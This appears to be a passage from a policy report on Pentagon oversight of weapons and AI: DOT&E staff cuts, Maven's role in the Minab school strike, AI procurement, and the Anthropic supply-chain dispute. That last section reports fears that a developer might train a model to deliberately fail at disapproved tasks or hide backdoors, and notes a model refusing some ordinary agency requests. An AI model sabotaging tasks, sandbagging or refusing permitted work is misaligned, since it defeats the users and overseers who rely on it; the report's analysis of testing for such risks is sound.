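These procedures are sensible, but they apply mainly to supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. The manual, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature. These kinds of AI have advanced the most since then.

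### The May 2025 order

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) to 30 civilian staff, writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there.

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* reported 94 employees, while CBS News reported 118 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Whichever figure is right, the order removed at least two thirds of the civilian staff.

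Hegseth said the changes would save more than $300 million a year, out of a budget of about $377 million. Even at $300,000 per post, the 96 staff posts he cut would save only about $29 million, so most of the saving had to come from ending outside support, which the memo also ordered. The main supplier of that support was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that provided technical analysis and managed the raw data from weapons tests. Its president told staff that the loss of funding was "devastating".

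Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". Democrats went further in an October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), which cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the President's planned missile defence system, but offered no direct evidence. They also complained that the department had refused to give Congress the review behind the memo. Releasing the review would be the simplest way to answer the charge of retaliation.

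### What GAO found

Congress asked GAO to examine the reorganisation. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), auditors worked from January to June 2026. They compared DOT&E's staffing records from before and after the memo, interviewed its officials and others at the Pentagon, and studied documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The appendix shows how many civilian posts each part of the office had:

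| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table lists 37 fewer posts for May than the 126 authorised, presumably because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. One of the abolished units handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office has since regained 15 posts, mostly in space and cyber, but land warfare has regained only one of the 15 posts it lost.

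The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight says the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, the first wholly new standard rifle since the M16. An Army aircraft meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters also left the list. Warren's office says the Army is trying to speed up that aircraft programme before testing is complete.

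Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. In 2024 the office had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post. It now has about 3.8, with 173 programmes and 45 posts. This comparison leaves out military staff and contractors, and some programmes need much more attention than others. But it supports the accounts of "action officers", the staff who assess individual programmes, who told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and resisting jamming.

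The end of outside support also cut off access to the institute's central store of test data for about two months, so staff who had just taken over programmes from departed colleagues couldn't look up earlier results. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. These problems would have slowed the work even if every action officer had stayed.

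The office also lost influence. Its deputy directors used to be in the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career rank, roughly equivalent to two-star generals. They could deal with the officers in charge of weapons programmes as equals, and they provided continuity when the director changed. Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated these posts and gave the deputies' duties to action officers, on top of their existing programmes. The director told GAO that he was trying to create lower-ranking senior supervisory posts to replace them.

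GAO concluded that the cuts limited how thoroughly DOT&E could oversee even major programmes, which the law requires it to cover. The law does not explicitly require it to oversee programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing and buying weapons, so a short-staffed office can easily drop them. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers feared that the services might choose the faster route partly to avoid tests.

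The reorganisation had some benefits. It streamlined some processes, according to GAO, and created a technical director post and a team for space and strategic weapons. GAO found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. This is only slightly reassuring because the audit ended about a year after the memo and weapons take years to develop. The action officers had an interest in defending their office, but the lost data access and the empty posts don't depend on their opinions.

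### The case for a smaller office

A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services already run the tests and write the first evaluations. The official said that a change in testing standards would be more worrying, and that the order did not appear to include one.

The department also argues that speed protects troops. In November 2025, when Hegseth announced wider changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons, he said he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In wartime, a drone with known faults may be much more useful than a better one that arrives in three years. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that his office was working with the services to remove duplication by combining developmental and operational tests where possible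 and reusing data from contractors' tests.

This is a good argument for testing earlier and sharing data, but a weaker one for cutting DOT&E, which mostly provides a second opinion on tests that the services would have to run anyway. Troops also can't work around a weapon's faults unless someone finds them. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning a weapon from the start, when faults are cheaper to fix. An action officer with twice as many programmes will have less time to take part in this planning. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but had carried out none by August 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

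Some warnings about the cuts were too pessimistic. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do all of the office's required work, especially the annual report. The office sent that report to Congress on 13 March 2026, according to DOT&E (2026). It approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports in fiscal 2025. But eight months of that year came before Hegseth's order, so the fiscal 2026 report will be a better test of what the smaller office can do.

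The public may find it harder to judge the effects of the staff cuts. By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Warren's letter. DOT&E also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. It was analysing its own workload when GAO finished the audit in June.

Until the office publishes that analysis, its old workload gives a rough idea of how many staff it needs. At the old ratio of 2.1 programmes per civilian post, overseeing the present 173 would take about 82 people. Adding the other roughly 95 faster-track efforts would bring that to about 127, almost exactly the number of posts before the cuts. Many of those efforts are small and might need less work, but the office would need more people if it doesn't get back its outside analysts.

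In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but left the Secretary to decide how much is enough. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to require oversight of faster-track programmes, whether the director has enough power over staffing, and whether the government should keep its own store of test data. Government ownership of the data would be useful at almost any staffing level, because testers would keep their access when a contract ended.

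### What DOT&E still does on AI

In 2023 DOT&E's chief learning and artificial intelligence officer presented the office's plans in Alexander (2023), *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. The office finished its AI testing manual in 2024. In fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, including attempts to deceive them.

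In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, DOT&E asks for people skilled in software integration and data analysis who could measure the performance and risks of AI systems. It also asks for simulated test ranges for autonomous systems. DOT&E plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testers have lost in the recent staff cuts, though it would have been better to do this before the cuts.

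The Pentagon's research and engineering office also works on AI testing. It published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and a companion guide from the Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the same office acknowledges that the tools for judging AI are "still emerging". Guidebooks help, but developmental testers can't replace an office that reports to Congress independently of the people building the systems.

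### How the military used Maven in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff turn it into lists of targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons for them.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped staff do in minutes what had taken hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, said humans had approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

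Air Force Times reported that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects in images, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, so the system may have improved. They also have little to do with what happened at Minab, where the target was a fixed site that had been in American databases for years.

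### What is known about the Minab strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported that it killed at least 123 children. If Iran's figure is right, the strike was the US military's deadliest for civilians since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991.

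An initial military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible for the attack on the school. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," but gave no evidence for another explanation. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, public records and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile had hit the school.

There is also good evidence that the intelligence was old. The school had once been part of the military compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show it had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs that database, did not directly address the database's flaws when Bloomberg asked, according to The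 Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

In September Bloomberg published the fullest account so far, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises that account, but its title overstates what the officials said. They described overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about the site, and it did not.

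Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible and that customers wanted it, but it doesn't show that the earlier version was defective.

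Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said human error caused the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources, who said the platform used to develop targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency".

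CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because a warning that a file is old is different from a warning that the building is now a school. If hundreds of files were marked as old, staff in a hurry may have stopped paying attention to that warning. They might also have assumed that the software would show a more prominent warning about anything serious.

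Maven could have contributed to the mistake even if it worked as designed. It let a limited number of people process far more targets without giving them more time to check each one. If 1% of the entries in a database are wrong, a list of 100 targets will contain about one mistake and a list of 1,000 about ten. The old, slower process would have used the same bad data, but staff would have had more time to notice the errors.

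None of these accounts ties the strike to the cuts at DOT&E, which judges whether systems work and does not check targets. A good operational test of Maven might have shown that staff expected it to catch outdated intelligence, but the test would not have corrected the database.

### Unpublished findings

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that the later delay was due to the need to examine further mistakes that went back years. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is misleading at best, because the school had separate entrances and a play area.

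In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week, and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it.

Some findings may reveal how the military collects intelligence or plans attacks, so the Pentagon has reason to withhold parts of them. But other commands and allied forces need to know whether staff ignored a warning or never received one, because the first problem would require better training and more time, and the second would require changes to the software or the database.

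### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers Maven

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its strictest rules apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must go through rigorous, realistic testing.

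Maven does not fit that description, because it recommends targets and people decide whether to attack them. People had approved the target of the Tomahawk missiles that reportedly hit the school. The directive also covers some less autonomous weapons, but not systems that are not weapons. Maven therefore appears to fall outside the special review, even though it can influence far more attacks than a single autonomous weapon.

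This distinction is defensible. A person who approves a target can notice a mistake, refuse the recommendation and answer for the decision. If the Pentagon required a senior review for every program that helps staff sort intelligence, it would delay many harmless tools. But the protection of human approval depends on the person having enough time and information to disagree. Someone who spends two minutes on a target and sees only the database entry behind the recommendation can do little more than confirm it.

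DOT&E's manual on AI is broader than the directive. It covers systems that incorporate AI, whether or not they are weapons, and includes testing how people and machines work together. The Pentagon could use those methods to test targeting tools at the speed of a real campaign, with some files in the database deliberately left outdated. Such a test would have been directly relevant to Minab. The Pentagon would need testers who understand both AI and targeting, and it would have to revise the manual's exclusion of generative AI if the tools used generative AI.

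### The loss of civilian-harm staff

The staff cuts that investigators linked to the Minab strike were in the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which help commanders avoid killing civilians. Bloomberg reported that the department, on Hegseth's orders, had cut these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

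It is uncertain whether a larger team would have stopped the strike. If a basic check of recent satellite images and public maps takes 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or 25 hours each for a team of ten. One person working around the clock would need more than ten days. The full team could have done it only by starting before the war or concentrating on targets near homes and schools. But the school in Minab would have been relatively easy to identify, because images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website.

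Software could do some of this checking. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing military databases with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person, according to The Decoder. This would take few resources relative to the harm of a mistaken strike, and would have had a good chance of catching the error in this case. It would be less reliable where maps are poor, and an enemy could label a base as a school. Someone would still have to investigate each conflict, and one person at Central Command could not have kept up with 1,000 targets in a day.

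Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability after the first findings became public. Restoring the ten posts at Central Command would be a cheap first step, since the nine missing staff would cost $2.7 million a year even at $300,000 each. They would also need the authority to delay a strike while they checked, because a warning may not protect anyone if planners can ignore it to save time.

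## How the Pentagon buys AI and who judges it

Private companies build most of the AI that American forces use, so the Defense Department's oversight of a system often begins with the contract. The contract determines whether officials can test the system, who controls its data and how hard it would be to switch suppliers. It can also limit how the military may use the system. A disagreement about such limits led the department to ban Anthropic from its systems in March 2026.

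### The ordinary route from requirement to contract

A military service normally first writes a requirement describing what it needs, then finds room for the purchase in its budget. The services plan about two years ahead, so a need that a unit identifies in spring 2026 will usually wait for the fiscal 2028 budget. The President sends that budget to Congress in early 2027, and the money arrives in October 2027 at the earliest.

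Contracting officers also have to research the market, publish a request for proposals, score the bids and negotiate. Losing bidders can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at Defense. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which follows the same basic rules, told GAO that awarding a contract could take two years.

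The leading AI models can change several times in that period. The budget also separates money for developing a system from money for maintaining it. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not fit how AI works.

The slow route gives the government some protection. Contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for purchases, include standard clauses on inspection, data and termination. The government usually gets broad rights to software it paid a company to develop, but for commercial software it normally accepts much the same licence as other customers.

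### Faster routes and the rights they leave open

The Defense Department has three main ways to buy AI faster. One is an "other transaction agreement", a deal that falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. The department can use one to pay for a prototype. If the prototype succeeds and companies competed for the original award, the department can order full production from the same company without another competition.

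In a "commercial solutions opening", the department publishes a problem and companies pitch existing or adapted products. The best pitches lead to a contract or an "other transaction" agreement. The department's Defense Innovation Unit aims to finish this process in 60 to 90 days.

The "software pathway" is a set of management rules, so officials can combine it with any kind of contract. A programme on this pathway must deliver working software within about a year of its first funding, and at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred pathway for software and made commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements the default ways to buy.

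| Route | Right to test | Rights to data and software | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Standard inspection clauses, plus any AI tests in the requirement | Standard clauses, or a commercial licence | A new competition, which is open but slow |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Easy after a prototype, but production can go to the same company without competition |
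| Commercial solutions opening | Depends on the agreement that follows | Usually close to a commercial licence | Officials can fund several companies at once and compare them |
| Software pathway | Programmes must plan tests and collect users' views regularly | Programmes must plan early for the rights they need | Frequent releases give regular chances to switch, if the government holds the data |

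The flexibility of other transaction agreements can help either side. A government negotiator with good technical advice could get stronger testing rights than the standard clauses provide, but one without it may not know what to ask for. GAO has also warned that these agreements may reduce accountability and transparency.

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including Defense, said limited access to experts such as data scientists made it harder to buy AI. Two projects at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show what can go wrong. In one, staff used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a planning tool, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In the other, FEMA could not share a model's maps of disaster damage with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights to do so.

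The Pentagon's Maven programme had similar trouble at first. Officials told GAO that they began without well-defined requirements because they wanted new tools as quickly as possible. They said they then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They later added performance measures to their contracts and gave several companies small contracts so they could test the products before making a larger purchase. After a two-day meeting on data rights, they still wanted more training on the subject.

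Expertise can also save money. Companies offered the Army AI targeting software for its planned XM-30 infantry vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army rejected the offer after calculating that licences alone would cost more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of nearly 1,700 vehicles.

### Guidance and staff that the department has yet to define

In June 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. GAO had interviewed 13 private companies about how they bought AI, and recommended that the department draw on the companies' experience. According to DefenseScoop (2023), officials had paused work on the guidance until the newly created Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had a clearer plan.

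GAO lists its main recommendation as partly addressed and its three recommendations to the Army, Navy and Air Force as open, although its latest notes on them date from late 2024 and early 2025. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted a framework to help officials make decisions about AI, which was under internal review. The services were waiting for the CDAO's strategy, and the Navy said it would update its guidance within 90 days of that strategy. If the AI strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026 counts, the Navy's update was due in April.

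A second report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2023), found that the Defense Department could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which positions needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs, but no office was responsible for marking those jobs in its personnel records, so it could not reliably count its AI specialists or forecast how many more it would need.

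In 2024 the department said it would mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish related guidance by March 2027, but that it needed more money to do all of this. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Two of the three recommendations remain open, and the department has partly addressed the third, on making its personnel plans consistent.

The department has acted on some other advice. GAO closed a recommendation about what AI strategies should contain after the CDAO issued a strategy in November 2023. But in the 2026 audit, officials at all the agencies said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that Defense require its officials to record what they learned from each purchase, including useful contract clauses, and share it with other agencies. The department agreed. Recording and sharing these lessons would take little effort, and would help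 most where a contracting officer has no specialist to ask.

### Changes at the CDAO

The CDAO had three permanent chiefs in just over a year. Radha Plumb left with the Biden administration in January 2025. Doug Matty took over that spring and left in December. In January 2026, Hegseth chose Cameron Stanley, who had worked on Maven. Acting officials ran the office between appointments. Several senior technical staff also left in 2025.

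Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has overseen the office since August 2025. The office had signed the agreement at issue in the dispute with Anthropic, and Michael both led the negotiations over its terms and wrote the memo describing the company as a security risk. He may know the company well after months of arguing with it, but he is not an independent judge of the danger it poses.

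### The four agreements of 2025

By July 2025 the Pentagon had other transaction agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It had announced OpenAI's in June. The companies were to develop prototypes showing how their most advanced models could help with military operations and office work.

The department did not have to spend the full $200 million. It initially committed just under $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, about 1% of the maximum. Starting small with four companies was a sensible way to buy a technology whose leading supplier might change within months.

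The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the Pentagon checked one of these suppliers, Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. In June 2025 the government also approved Claude for use with its most sensitive unclassified information.

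The Pentagon and the companies that host the model also test each new version of Claude before use. Testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the Pentagon has installed a version, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The procedure is reasonable, but a description of it does not show how difficult the tests were or how many people ran them.

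Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The company had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

Restrictions can cause unintended practical problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

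### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 then told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the court's order, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

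Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

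On 2 March Michael signed the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat. The two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use might leave commanders without a tool they had planned to rely on. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The company later told the Pentagon it did not object to that use.

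The department also feared sabotage. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models. A more plausible worry is that Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to perform badly at tasks the company disapproved of.

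In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supported the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans from their data. He said the company based its limits on Claude's use on what it knew about its models, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

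Anthropic argued in court that the designation punished it for its public views, and that the government had skipped required procedures and misused laws meant to guard against sabotage. The government's behaviour gives these claims some support. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. In April, news outlets reported that the department's own National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

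Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Ending the agreement and moving to a supplier that accepted its terms would have removed the unwanted restrictions without requiring officials to show that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

### Two courts and two results

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

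| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on risks to national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
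| Appeal or review sought | The government appealed against the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the only justification in the record was Michael's four-page memo. The court's order notes that nothing in the record discussed less drastic measures.

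The appeals court in Washington saw the risk differently. When it refused to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, it weighed the military's need for AI during the war with Iran against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to fail at tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

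Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. Morse expected it to do so because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

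For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The California ruling went against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Whether the Pentagon can check the models it buys

The litigation raised the question of whether the Pentagon can adequately check any supplier's AI models. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not rely on its own checks. Two of the Washington judges had expressed similar doubts in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

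The lawyers were right that testing cannot rule out a hidden flaw that appears only in rare conditions, even when it shows that a model performs well on the tasks testers try. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. If Pentagon testers cannot detect sabotage in Claude, replacing Anthropic with a competitor does not remove the weakness, because they cannot detect sabotage in the competitor's model either.

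The government answered that it trusted the other companies more. A supplier that openly opposes a use does have more reason to undermine it. But trust does little to protect against flaws that the supplier doesn't know about, or that a foreign spy or disgruntled employee has introduced. Better testing would help with all of these risks, whichever company the Pentagon chose.

The Pentagon could also protect itself against a bad update by using the old version of a model while it tests the new one, since an installed model does not change unless someone replaces it. This works best if the contract guarantees access to the old version for a year or so.

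### How hard it was to change supplier

The 180 days for removing Claude ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier, and Michael said some of its users preferred the newer models from OpenAI and xAI.

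The migration was fast for the Pentagon but still took more than six months. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had agreements with four developers, but its classified work had depended on a single model. Signing a second supplier provides little protection until its model is approved, installed and tested on the same networks.

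The new tools have limits too. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build AI agents or connect the models to an email inbox. This is one person's experience, but it shows why the number of models on a platform is a poor measure of progress.

### The acquisition overhaul and the AI strategy

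Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul put related programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives", who can move money between programmes more freely than the officials they replaced. He also told buyers to favour commercial products and keep at least two qualified suppliers into early production. For AI, the two-supplier requirement may be the most useful change, because the department can refuse bad terms if it has a tested alternative.

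The January 2026 strategy went further on speed, requiring officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release and to treat a company's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion when buying. A new board can waive internal rules that hold up projects. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow their users' intentions.

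There is a good case for the 30-day target, because old models make mistakes that new ones avoid and an opponent may already be using the new ones. But the target will create a lot of work for testers. If four companies each release four models a year, the Pentagon will have 16 to judge. Giving each the full 30 days would take 480 days of testing a year, so testers would often have to examine two at once.

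The number of uses matters even more than the number of models. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time would take roughly 300 trials. If each trial takes an hour of a person's time, testing 16 models a year this way for a single use would take 4,800 hours, or the work of nearly three people. Testing them for ten different uses would take about 27 people. Automated tests would reduce the work, but people would still have to design them and investigate odd results.

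The "any lawful use" clause also leaves more for the government to judge. Anthropic had decided that its model was not ready for autonomous warfare and limited that use in its terms. Without such limits, military testers and lawyers have to decide whether the model is ready. They know far more about warfare than the developer does, but less about how its model tends to fail. A contract could allow all lawful uses and still require the developer to disclose known weaknesses and test results for each use.

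### Common tests, shared facilities and specialist buyers

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The framework would let one office reuse another's results, but it is due 17 months after Hegseth's order to speed up deployment. The act also created a task force on AI "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where staff can test models.

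Shared facilities would probably save more time than separate ones in each service. The General Services Administration already gives leading models the same set of tests to see whether new versions are worth their often higher prices, GAO reported. Defense could use such results to judge general abilities and reserve its own testers for military tasks on classified networks.

Contracting officers need specialist help as well. The Defense Innovation Unit trains a small number of them to buy commercial technology, and the department could expand that programme. Officers also need an engineer on the team before they sign, when the government can still insist on testing rights, and afterwards to check what the company delivers. White House guidance already tells civilian agencies to form such teams, and Maven's managers built their own.

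None of the reforms came with a clear increase in evaluators. The independent testing office, DOT&E, lost most of its civilian posts the same year the Pentagon signed the four agreements, and its manual on testing AI does not cover generative models. The total number of evaluators could still have grown, because some work elsewhere in the department or for contractors. But the department has not finished identifying its AI workforce, so it would have trouble showing an increase.

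Paying for more evaluators would be easier than finding them. Congress let the CHIPS Program Office spend 2% of its money on running the programme. The four AI agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, and 2% of that would be $16 million, or $8 million a year over two years. The Institute for Progress estimates that each person at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, so this would pay for roughly 23 evaluators. Actual spending may be well below the ceiling, so Congress would do better to fund a minimum number of posts than a percentage.

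## Proposals to create a stronger AI regulator

The Defense Department can set conditions for the models it buys, but no federal law gives officials a regular way to evaluate a frontier model before its public release. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026. The most modest would give CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, a permanent legal basis. The strongest would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let Commerce block a model's release.

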